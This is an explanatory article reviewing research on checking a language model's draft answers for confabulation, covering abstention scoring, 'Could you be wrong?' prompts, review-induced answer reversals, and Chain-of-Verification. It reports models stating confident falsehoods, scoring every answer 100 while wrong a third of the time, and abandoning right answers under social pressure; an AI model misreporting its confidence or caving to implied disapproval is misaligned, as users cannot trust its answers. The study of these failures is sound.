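# Counterfactual self-questioning and confabulation probes: checking a language model's answer before the user sees it

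## What a check on a draft answer does, and how to tell whether it works

Counterfactual self-questioning and confabulation probes are ways to check a language model's draft answer before the user sees it. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces text by predicting it piece by piece, and it can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. Counterfactual self-questioning means asking the model to suppose that its answer, or a step in it, is wrong, and to work out what would follow or what would reveal the error. A confabulation probe is any test for signs that the model made up an answer, whether by asking questions, comparing repeated answers or reading the model's internal states. The checker, which examines the draft, can be the same model prompted again, another model, or a small classifier that sorts answers into likely right and likely wrong.

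It is far from obvious that a model can check its own draft answer, but one objection is weaker than it looks because of how false answers arise. The objection is that a model would already have given the right answer if it had it, and otherwise has nothing to compare the draft with.

### Where fluent falsehoods come from

Developers begin by training a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, a stage they call pretraining. None of that text carries a true-or-false label. What the model picks up is pattern. Spelling has one, grammar has one, and large models rarely slip on either, but a private person's birthday follows no pattern at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's own birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1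 January. (He was born in autumn.)

The paper turns this into a theorem by way of a sorting task. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort it with the model's own probabilities: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it more than a certain threshold probability, and as an error otherwise. Then

*error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × error rate of the sorting − |V|/|E| − δ*

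where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities, at that threshold, depart from those of the training text. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and the ordinary training objective pushes δ towards zero. What remains is a floor under the error rate. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even when the text itself contains no errors.

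Later training should remove these inventions, but it removes only some of them. OpenAI attributes the rest to how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers pick models and methods by such scores, so they unintentionally select for guessing. OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined to answer the other 52%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead. This shows that ranking by accuracy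 ignores how often a model is wrong rather than silent, but it is harder to establish whether leaderboards caused the guessing. The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two explanations for hallucination besides OpenAI's: training on human ratings favours answers that agree with the rater, and no language model can match the truth on every possible input, according to a proof by Xu and colleagues. Kalai and colleagues reply that falsehoods are inevitable only for a model that must answer. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else, never states a falsehood.

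Abstention means withholding an answer, for example by saying "I don't know". It makes the dilemma about self-audit less severe, because a checker only has to detect that nothing in the model supports the draft date for Kalai's birthday, which may be much easier than finding the correct date. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no ability in Māori, which can simply decline a question in that language, while a model with limited ability has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

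### A word from neurology

Most people call these falsehoods hallucinations. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, objected that a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and that there is no evidence that a language model perceives anything. They proposed "confabulation", the clinical word for false details that a patient produces without recognising them as false or intending to deceive. The term goes back to Korsakoff's accounts of amnesic patients, according to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a review of memory research. In 1901 Bonhoeffer described a "confabulation of embarrassment", in which a patient covers a gap in memory.

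*Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, describes Henry, whose memory suffered after damage to the frontal part of his brain. He had been married for 30 years but said it was four months. When someone asked how he could then have four children, he replied that they were adopted, which was also false. Questioning a model about a false answer may likewise lead it to defend the answer instead of correcting it. A plausible manner doesn't help the questioner tell true answers from false ones either. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a patient, MG, who told his radiologist that he had come to the hospital that day with a friend who needed admission. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

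*Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) finds that confabulation in people and in language models looks similar in observable behaviour, since both fill gaps with coherent material. It finds the mechanisms fundamentally different, because a language model has no memories of lived experience to lose.

In computing, "confabulation" has acquired a broad and a narrow meaning. The generative AI volume of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), published by the US standards institute NIST, uses it for any erroneous content that a system presents with confidence, including output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier output. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reserves it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that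 the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts off the model's random choices of words). For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib, with identical instructions each time, sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. This narrow definition excludes systematic failures of reasoning and falsehoods that a model repeats every time because its training text contained them.

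For judging a check, the most useful definition of confabulation lies between the two. In this sense, a confabulation is a fluent false claim that a model produces where it lacks the knowledge. Such claims often vary between samples, which are independent answers to the same prompt. When they do, semantic entropy, which measures how much the samples differ in meaning, can detect them. A consistent error is a false answer that the model gives confidently in nearly every sample, and it can't be distinguished from knowledge by looking only at the model's answers.

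### How often the draft is wrong

The usefulness of a check depends on how many drafts are wrong before it starts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of 2025 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the OpenAI argument. They also tried a simple check in which the model answers twice, the same model judges whether the two answers are consistent, and the system then either gives the first answer or abstains. The percentages below are calculated by subtraction from the published scores, and the remainder up to 100% is abstentions.

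| Model | Right, unchecked | Wrong, unchecked | Right, checked | Wrong, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

With Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and one in seven of the right ones. With Claude Opus 4.5, it removed only a third of the wrong answers, perhaps because that model had already abstained on a third of the questions and so avoided the errors that are easiest to catch. The falsehoods in the last column survived a comparison of two samples, so either the model made the same mistake twice or the judging step failed to detect the difference.

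The evidence for models released in 2026 is poorer. The website Live in the Future reprints figures from AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark, that give GPT-5.5 57% accuracy and an 86% "hallucination rate". These add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of all questions. If the 86% is the share of the remaining 43% that the model answered wrongly when it could have abstained, GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of all questions. The same reading gives roughly 15% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 21% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, though the site has only approximate accuracies for those two. The site also claims 1.51 wrong answers for every right one, apparently by dividing 86 by 57, but that ratio is impossible if 57% of questions were answered correctly. These figures are second-hand and only a rough guide, but error rates on hard factual questions still appear to have been above 10%. Neither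 benchmark measures how often a model errs in ordinary use, where many questions are easier.

### Pass, revise or withhold

A checker can let the draft pass, revise it, or withhold it. As milder alternatives to withholding, Farquhar and colleagues mention warning the user that an answer is unreliable or running a search on the question.

Revision has the greatest potential benefit because only revision can turn a wrong answer into a right one, but it can also make a right answer wrong. The repair rate is the share of wrong drafts that the check corrects, and the damage rate is the share of right drafts that it makes wrong. A checker that only withholds answers cannot introduce a new falsehood, but it can withhold a right answer. A false alarm is a right draft that the checker flags as wrong.

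Checks also differ in what they can consult. A closed-book check uses only the model's existing knowledge. It can expose a contradiction, a calculation error or an answer that changes between samples, but if the same model does the checking, it is unlikely to catch a falsehood absorbed from the training text. A check that uses outside evidence, usually from a search, can correct such an error if it finds the right document and the checker reads it correctly. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes using both approaches as layers in medical settings, where the model retrieves information from pre-approved sources and also fact-checks its answer before finalising it. The paper presents this as a way to reduce risk, which it considers impossible to eliminate.

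A natural rule is to withhold an answer when confidence in it falls below a threshold. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points, then an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is better than abstaining only if *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9.

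The rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. When Kalai and colleagues set the terms in the prompt to match penalties of 3 and 9, all four models in the table still answered too often. Without the check, they all scored below zero, which is the score for abstaining on every question.

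Calibration is not enough either. A model that is right on 70% of questions and attaches 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. For that, it needs higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones, which Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) call sensitivity in *Metacognition in LLMs*, their survey of research on self-monitoring in language models. Some of the studies they survey report behaviour that resembles genuine self-monitoring, while others conclude that models are still far from useful judgements of their own confidence.

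### The arithmetic of a check

Let *e* be the error rate of the drafts, *r* the repair rate and *d* the damage rate. If every draft is either right or wrong and the checker revises but never withholds, accuracy changes by

*e·r − (1 − e)·d*

The first term counts the wrong drafts that the check repairs, and the second counts the right drafts that it damages. For example, if a checker repairs 20% of wrong drafts and damages 5% of right ones, accuracy rises by 5 percentage points when 40% of drafts are wrong. When 20% are wrong, accuracy doesn't change, because the gain and the loss are both 4 points. When 5% are wrong, accuracy falls by nearly 4 points. To avoid lowering accuracy, the repair rate must be at least (1 − *e*)/*e* times the damage rate, where *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong. That ratio is 4 at a 20% error rate and 19 at 5%, so for the same repair rate, a more accurate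 model needs a checker with a lower damage rate.

Flagging has the same base-rate problem. Suppose a checker flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 20% of 1,000 drafts are wrong, it flags 120 of the 200 wrong answers and 80 of the 800 right ones, so 120 of its 200 flags are correct. If only 5% are wrong, it flags 30 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the 950 right ones, so 30 of its 125 flags are correct. The checker is equally accurate on wrong answers and on right ones in both cases, but the share of flags that are false alarms rises from 40% to 76%.

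Whether those flags are worth acting on depends on the stakes. In the 5% case, withholding every flagged answer cuts the error rate among the remaining answers from 5% to about 2.3%, but it blocks 95 right answers along with 30 wrong ones. Under the scoring rule above, that is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. This might be acceptable in a hospital but probably not in a trivia app. The flagging rates will also vary with the questions. Two samples tend to agree on easy questions, so a check based on agreement should raise fewer false alarms on them. An experimenter therefore has to measure both rates on the kind of question the checker will be used for.

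### The same computation, spent on more samples

Every check takes computation. The consistency check in the table uses three calls to the model, two for the answers and one for the comparison. The same three calls could instead produce three answers for a majority vote. If a model answers a question correctly in 70% of independent samples, at least two of three samples are right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784), a gain of 8 points without any self-examination. If the model is right in only 30% of samples, the figure drops to 22%, and if it makes the same error every time, voting changes nothing. A check might be worth the computation in those two cases. But beating a single answer isn't enough to show that a three-call check's questions caused the improvement.

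Kalai and colleagues told models that abstaining would score zero and had each model pick the better of its own two samples. Accuracy rose by one or two points, though they acknowledge that they did not equalise compute between the arms. A check that revises the answer using three model calls and gains a point or two has roughly matched this simple procedure.

The prompt's wording needs the same care. Without any check, Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of the questions right when it wasn't told about the scoring, and 46% when it was told that only right answers counted. If an experiment compares a checked answer with a single unchecked one under different instructions, a gain that seems to come from self-questioning could easily have come from the extra samples or the instructions.

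## Asking the model "Could you be wrong?"

The simplest way to question a draft answer is to ask the model, in general terms, whether it could be wrong. This works for any topic because the question doesn't mention a specific error or require an outside document, and it takes only one more call to the model. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, recommends the question for drawing out relevant knowledge that a model has but left out of its answer. Hills, a psychologist, took the question from research on human judgement.

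### What the question does for people

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, attributed several biases in social judgement to people not considering possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. Their two experiments tested how people interpret new evidence about social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Participants were led to consider the opposite either by direct instruction or by materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, this reduced bias more than telling participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, which suggests that people benefit more from being told what to consider than from being told to try harder.

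In a premortem, people apply the same idea to a decision by supposing it has turned out to be wrong and then explaining why that might have happened. Hills counts premortems among the effective methods but doesn't report a measured gain from them.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, did measure accuracy. They asked 101 students at the University of Basel to estimate the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity, and then to estimate each date again. Before the second estimate, 50 of the students had to assume that their first one was wrong, think of reasons why, and decide whether it was more likely too high or too low. The other 51 simply estimated again. Averaging each student's two estimates reduced the error by 4.1% for students who had imagined being wrong and by 0.3% for those who had not. Averaging a student's estimate with a stranger's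 reduced it by 7.1%. For 12 of the 50 students who had imagined being wrong, the average was less accurate than their first estimate.

The gain came from averaging the two guesses. Suppose an event took place in 1800 and someone guesses 1850, then 1720. The second guess is worse than the first, but the average, 1785, is only 15 years off because the errors partly cancel. Imagining being wrong made the two guesses more likely to fall on opposite sides of the true date (13.6% of cases, against 7.9%). The second guesses alone were only slightly better than the first, and the difference could have been chance. This matters for language models because most of their answers can't be averaged. There is no midpoint between KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D, the two answers a model gave about the cancer drug Sotorasib, so a checker has to choose one.

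Even the tenfold advantage of imagining being wrong is disputed. White and Antonakis reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* and found that the advantage depends on the measure. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated the improvement on each question and taken each student's median. Students who simply estimated again repeated their first date on 20% of the questions, which counts as no improvement, and 29 of those 51 students had a median of exactly zero. Students who had imagined being wrong almost never repeated a date. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. By that measure, the error fell by 5.1 years whether or not the students had imagined being wrong. In *Think Twice and Then*, Herzog and Hertwig (2014) still maintain that urging people to think differently increases the gain from averaging.

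Hills cites the original result as about a tenfold improvement and doesn't mention the reanalysis. There is good evidence that people's estimates improve when they average a second estimate with their first. It is much less clear that they need to imagine being wrong to get that benefit.

### Three answers that Hills questioned

Hills bases the case for asking models this question on how they produce text. A model responds to a prompt with what usually follows such a prompt, which tends to be the popular, familiar account. It may also have learned the objections to that account, but the prompt doesn't make them a likely response. Once the model has written a draft, that text becomes part of its input, and "Could you be wrong?" makes criticism of the draft a natural continuation. Hills concludes that a model has to write something down before it can evaluate it.

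He demonstrated this on ChatGPT-4o in July 2025 with three cases, each in a new chat. He ran each case more than ten times and reports consistently getting the same kind of reply. He also reports comparable results from Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

One case was a word-pairing task from research on implicit bias. Hills told ChatGPT to assign either "Sara" or "John" to each of 14 words and add no other text. It gave all seven domestic words, such as "home" and "wedding", to Sara and all seven career words, such as "salary" and "office", to John. When Hills asked whether it could be wrong, it replied that its answer had followed "traditional gender-role stereotypes" and offered to redo the list on another basis. The disclosure is useful, but the task has no correct answer, and the instructions had ruled out any explanation. Asking "Why did you answer that way?" might have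 produced the same disclosure, but Hills didn't try it.

The medical case is closer to confabulation. Griot and colleagues had written exam questions about the Glianorex, an organ that doesn't exist, to see whether models would admit that they couldn't answer. The best model they tested, GPT-4o, admitted this only 3.7% of the time. Hills gave ChatGPT one of these questions, which asked who was most likely to have "Glianorex Hyperactivity Disorder". ChatGPT chose a male health worker with a family history of the disorder, though "I don't know or cannot answer" was among the options. After the follow-up question, it wrote that the condition "appears to be a hypothetical or fictional disorder". To check whether ChatGPT had simply read about the Glianorex, Hills invented another disease, Clapzym Morphistic Disorder, and ChatGPT recognised that as fictional too.

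So the model could produce the information that would have justified abstaining, but it did so only when prompted. However, Hills didn't ask the same question about a real but obscure disease. A model that calls every unfamiliar disease fictional would pass his test, and it would also reject correct answers about rare conditions.

In the remaining case, Hills asked for a description of the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people choose less readily, or are less satisfied, when they have more options. ChatGPT described the effect, its supposed causes and a famous experiment in which shoppers bought more jam from a display of six flavours than from one of 24. It left out a meta-analysis of 50 experiments that found an average effect of "virtually zero". When Hills asked whether it could be wrong, ChatGPT mentioned failed replications, publication bias and critical meta-analyses. This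 answer was more informative, but its closing summary still called the effect "a real and supported phenomenon under certain conditions", which is more favourable than an average near zero suggests.

Hills also recommends asking repeatedly until the model has no further criticisms. He gave ChatGPT a moral dilemma from a study that had found omission bias in language models, meaning a preference for harmful inaction over harmful action. The first "Could you be wrong?" produced a list of more familiar biases, and omission bias appeared, along with many others, only after he had asked several times. Repeated asking may suit someone exploring a topic, but an automated check can't use it to tell when an answer is good enough, because a model can list possible faults even in a correct answer.

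The main weakness of the demonstration is that Hills chose answers he already knew to be flawed. In all three printed exchanges, ChatGPT began by conceding that it could be wrong, which is true of nearly any answer. If a model also concedes this about right answers, the concession doesn't help identify the wrong ones. If 200 of 1,000 drafts were wrong, it would flag all 1,000, and 800 of the flags would be false alarms. Hills couldn't count false alarms because he had no set of questions with known answers. He also didn't score the revised answers, so his results give no repair rate or damage rate. An experiment could supply these rates by mixing invented diseases with real ones and counting how many good answers the model abandons.

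Hills wanted to help people make decisions. A person who reads both replies can ignore a weak objection, but a program that checks drafts before anyone sees them has to either act on the objection or discard it.

### Reviewing right and wrong answers alike

Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, included the kind of control that Hills's demonstration lacks: they asked three models from 2024 to review every answer, right or wrong. One set of 187 questions tested causal judgement, for example whether a nurse's mistake caused the death of a man who was already dying. Another set of 250 asked whether an argument was logically valid. After each answer, they prompted the model with "Please think again carefully". This is vaguer than "Could you be wrong?" and closer to the instruction to be fair and unbiased that Lord and colleagues had found less effective.

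Both sets offer only two possible answers, so changing a wrong answer always repairs it and changing a right one always damages it. The published rates of change are therefore also the rates of repair and damage.

| Task and model | Right at first | Repair rate | Damage rate | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal judgement, GPT-4o | 67% | 23% | 13% | 66% |
| Causal judgement, GPT-4-turbo | 70% | 86% | 51% | 60% |
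| Causal judgement, Mistral Large 2 | 68% | 100% | 80% | 45% |
| Logical validity, GPT-4o | 62% | 30% | 12% | 66% |
| Logical validity, GPT-4-turbo | 66% | 98% | 83% | 45% |
| Logical validity, Mistral Large 2 | 68% | 99% | 98% | 33% |

Review improved accuracy in only one of the six cases. Mistral Large 2 reversed nearly every answer about logical validity. Since 68% of those answers had been right, its accuracy fell well below the 50% expected from guessing.

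When asked to think again about questions of logical validity, GPT-4-turbo corrected 98% of its mistakes but also abandoned 83% of its correct answers. Questioning only its wrong answers would be misleading because it would show only the corrections. Pawitan and Holmes compare this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its handler. Here, the questioner knows that the answer is wrong and reveals this by asking the question.

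On the same causal judgement questions, how often the models changed their answers depended heavily on the wording of the request. "Please think again carefully" led Mistral Large 2 to change 87% of its answers. The figure was 71% when the prompt explained that the questioners always ask their model to double-check, and 1% when that same prompt followed a request for a confidence score. Across the three conditions, the rate fell from 61% to 50% to 33% for GPT-4-turbo, and from 17% to 4% to 2% for GPT-4o. If the changes had reflected the models' uncertainty about each answer, explaining that double-checking was routine shouldn't have made so much difference. Pawitan and Holmes suggest that a bare request to think again may imply that the user wants a different answer.

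Asking for the confidence score directly was no better. On the logic questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo scored every answer 100 out of 100, though about a third of their answers were wrong.

The results improve somewhat if the model reasons more carefully before its first answer. Pawitan and Holmes repeated the test with Self-Discover, a method in which the model first plans how to reason about the question. GPT-4-turbo then abandoned only 13% of its correct causal judgements and corrected 44% of the wrong ones, and review raised its accuracy from 71% to 76%. GPT-4o gained two points on each task. But GPT-4-turbo's accuracy on logical validity still fell from 74% to 57%, and Mistral Large 2 lost at least 20 points on both tasks.

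A second review doesn't solve the problem either. Pawitan and Holmes asked GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo to think again twice and took the majority of the three answers. Their figures imply that the two extra calls changed accuracy by no more than about 1.5 percentage points on either task. Many answers had probably changed and then changed back.

Hou, Chang and colleagues (2025) report a related problem in *Knowing When to Critique*, using a much older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. They tested eight prompting methods, adding the sentence "Distinguish trick questions if needed" to each prompt. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell for all eight. It fell from 70% to 60% with ordinary step-by-step prompting, and from 76% to 18% with Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own draft and rewrites it. The added sentence came before the draft, so this was not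 a test of review, but it does suggest that a general invitation to be suspicious can make a model reject sound answers along with bad ones. The exact size of the drop deserves some caution, because Hou and colleagues are promoting a rival method and took several of the baseline scores from an earlier paper.

The same comparison offers some support for self-review. Without the extra sentence, Self-Refine scored 76% on TruthfulQA, compared with 70% for step-by-step prompting. On 50 questions with counterfactual premises, Self-Refine scored 20% and step-by-step prompting scored 24%, a difference of two questions.

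### How the first answer and outside criticism pull on the model

A model that reviews its draft normally has that draft in its input. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured what difference this makes. They gave models a city and two possible latitudes. After the model had chosen one, a second prompt asked for a final answer. That prompt showed the model's first answer in some trials and replaced it with "xx" in others. A person would still remember the choice, but a language model has no access to an earlier answer that isn't in its input.

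The second prompt also included advice attributed to another language model. The advice either agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blanked out, and the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as a figure between 50% and 100%. Kumaran and colleagues made up both the adviser and its advice so that they could control the advice exactly. The main experiments put 2,000 questions to Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, under each of 36 combinations of these conditions.

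They calculated confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the two options, so it never had to state a number. They rescaled these probabilities to match the model's actual accuracy as closely as possible. This confidence was quite informative before the model received any advice. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 88% of the time.

Showing Gemma its own answer made it less likely to switch. Across all types of advice, it switched in 32.5% of trials when the answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. With the answer visible and the advice blanked out, it never switched. Showing the answer also raised its confidence by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer gave no new information about the city. When the answer was hidden and there was no advice, its average confidence was almost exactly what it should have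 been.

Contrary advice had the opposite effect. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a rational reasoner should lose confidence. If the model has confidence *p* in its answer and an adviser with accuracy *a* picks the other option, then

*new confidence = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]*

For example, if a model is 90% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 79%, a drop of about 11 points. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, its confidence fell on average by 2.58 times the correct amount. In the example, that would be a drop of about 27 points, to 63%. Advice that agreed with the model had about 1.1 times the correct effect, so almost all the excess weight was on criticism.

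The formula implies that the model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. With an adviser who is right half the time, it should never abandon an answer it favours. But Gemma switched more often than not with this adviser whenever its confidence was below about 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 92% and 96%.

When both influences were present, they partly offset each other. After contrary advice, Gemma switched in 85% of trials with its answer hidden and 39% with it visible. GPT-4o switched in 88% of trials with its answer hidden and still switched in 84% with it visible. GPT-4o's confidence fell 2.44 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, and that of the larger Gemma 3 27B fell 3.40 times as much.

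Kumaran and colleagues attribute the model's attachment to a visible answer to a drive for consistency with its own earlier choice. The effect disappeared when the prompt presented the answer as another model's. Their tests also ruled out two other explanations. In an easy task where the model had to pick the even number out of two, they sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted error in 74.5% of trials, against 8.8% when the visible answer was its own, so it was not simply copying. The effect also persisted with fictional cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt, so a preference for text in the prompt over knowledge from training does not explain it.

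They think training on human ratings, which may reward deference, could partly explain why the models overreact to criticism. But deference alone would also make the models overreact to agreement, and they barely did.

These experiments included one early reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering. It also changed its answer less often when that answer was visible (18.1% of trials) than when it was hidden (42.6%). The test used only 150 questions per condition, and OpenAI's interface didn't provide the probabilities needed to measure confidence. Reasoning models have changed a lot since then, so this result is weak evidence about the ones in use in 2026.

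"Could you be wrong?" falls between an open invitation to reconsider and outright contradiction. It offers no rival answer, but it may suggest that the user has noticed a mistake. In the latitude trials, GPT-4o, the model behind Hills's printed examples, switched answers 0.7% of the time when its answer was visible and it received no advice, and 84% of the time after contradiction. In a separate task, it changed 17% of its causal judgements after "Please think again carefully". The tasks differ, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that social pressure in the prompt affects whether the model switches at least as much as the quality of the draft does.

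### Whether the doubt falls on the wrong answers

When the models tested by Pawitan and Holmes answered directly, without Self-Discover, they changed wrong answers more often than right ones, though the gap was tiny for Mistral Large 2 on logical validity, where it changed 99% of wrong answers and 98% of right ones. With Self-Discover, Mistral Large 2 was no more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Even when wrong answers were changed more often, the difference was often too small to improve accuracy. On causal judgement without Self-Discover, GPT-4-turbo was 1.7 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but at its error rate of 30%, the ratio had to be 2.3 for review to break even. Of the six cases in the table, only GPT-4o on logical validity exceeded its break-even ratio, with 2.5 against a required 1.6. At a ratio of 2.5, review would reduce accuracy if fewer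 than about 29% of drafts were wrong.

The doubt is more useful as a reason to withhold an answer. Suppose a system withholds every answer that the model changes and releases the rest. On the 187 causal questions, GPT-4-turbo started with about 131 right answers and 56 wrong ones. The system would release 64 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones, so 89% of the released answers would be right, compared with 70% before. It would withhold 67 right answers to stop 48 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. With Mistral Large 2 on logical validity, the same rule would withhold 98% of answers.

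The even-number experiment by Kumaran and colleagues suggests that open review should work well when the model can easily work out the answer again. The model could check the planted error against a reliable answer, but it could not do this for an obscure city's latitude, because a second attempt draws on the same uncertain knowledge as the first. The probabilities behind the first answer already separated right latitudes from wrong ones fairly well. If a developer has access to these probabilities, setting a threshold on them may be a better check than asking the model whether it has doubts, and it requires no second call.

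A reply to "Could you be wrong?" can still include specific objections, which are more useful than a general admission of doubt. A model could say "I could be wrong" about any answer, but if it says that a disorder is fictional, a program can look the disorder up in a medical database. A developer who uses Hills's question in an automated system should ignore the general admission and check only the specific objections, either by search or by asking the model narrower questions one at a time.

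## Breaking the answer into checking questions: Chain-of-Verification and VeriFY

A narrower check of a draft uses questions about one fact at a time, such as where Hillary Clinton was born. Chain-of-Verification generates these questions by prompting an ordinary model several times. VeriFY, a method from February 2026, trains a model to check its own answer with questions before it replies.

### One question per fact

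Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, set out four steps. The same model performs all of them, without any search:

1. It drafts an answer in the usual way.
2. It reads the user's question and the draft, and writes questions that would test the draft's claims.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It reads the draft together with the checking questions and their answers, and writes a final version.

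When Dhuliawala and colleagues asked ChatGPT to name politicians born in New York City, its list included Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The checking questions were about where each of them was born. The answers were Chicago for Clinton, Queens (part of New York City) for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg, so of the three, only Trump stayed on the final list.

ChatGPT wrote the wrong list even though it could give the right birthplaces. Clinton represented New York in the Senate and Bloomberg was the city's mayor, so both names fit the topic, and the model can write a list without first recalling where each person was born. Dhuliawala and colleagues found the same gap in Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. Only about 17% of the names in its lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly. These percentages measure different tasks, since the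 model has to come up with names for a list, while a checking question supplies one. Chain-of-Verification relies on checking a name being easier than coming up with one.

The form of the checking question also matters. A yes/no question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York City?" repeats the draft's error, and ChatGPT tended to agree with such questions whether or not the claim was right. On lists from Wikipedia categories, 22% of the final entries were right when the model wrote open questions and 19% when it wrote yes/no questions. The test had only 55 list questions, so the difference is weak evidence by itself.

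### Why the draft has to be out of sight

In the simplest version of Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues call "joint", the model writes the checking questions and their answers together, with the draft still in its input. Language models tend to repeat what is in their input, so the answer meant to check a false claim in the draft becomes more likely to repeat it. The "two-step" version puts the questions in a new prompt without the draft. The "factored" version also gives each question its own prompt, so that one answer can't influence the next.

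| Test of Llama 65B | Draft | Checked, draft visible | Checked, draft hidden (factored) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of a given profession born in a given city: entries that are right | 17% | 29% | 32% |
| Wikipedia categories: entries that are right | 12% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with several short answers: F1 | 39% | 46% | 48% |
| Biographies: claims with support | 56% | 61% | 64% |

F1 combines precision, here the share of the model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the expected answers that it gives. Hiding the draft helped on all four tests, but only by two to seven points, and on three of them most of the overall gain came from asking the checking questions, not from hiding the draft. On the birthplace lists, the two-step version scored 36%, higher than the version with a separate prompt for each question, so there is no clear case for separate prompts. Both versions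 prevent the model from copying the draft.

Later researchers have mostly kept the checking answers independent of the draft. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), a paper on finding errors in mathematical solutions, uses the factored version of Chain-of-Verification for comparison because it stops the model from repeating its original reasoning. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also prompts the model to answer independently of any previous response. This instruction is no substitute for removing the draft, because a model can't ignore part of its input on request.

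### What the revision removed

Llama 65B's birthplace lists averaged 0.59 right names and 2.95 wrong ones. The two-step check cut the wrong names by 77%, to 0.68, but also cut the right ones to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this loss relatively small, although it is more than a third of the right names. The loss is about what one would expect from a model that gets 30% of birthplaces wrong, since a right name is removed whenever the model gets that person's birthplace wrong. Even so, the check removed about 11 wrong names for each right one, which is worthwhile for most purposes, though nearly two thirds of the remaining names were still wrong.

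The loss was much smaller on the Wikipedia categories, which included Mexican animated horror films and the endemic orchids of Vietnam. The factored check cut wrong entries from 4.05 to 1.52 per list, and right ones only from 0.55 to 0.52. (The paper gives 22% as the share of right entries after the check, but these counts imply 25%.)

Checking a list mostly deletes items from it, so the 418 questions with several short answers give better evidence that checking can repair an answer. One of them asks who invented the first printing press and in what year, and expects "Johannes Gutenberg, 1450". With the factored check, recall rose from 38% to 46%, so the final answers contained correct items missing from the drafts.

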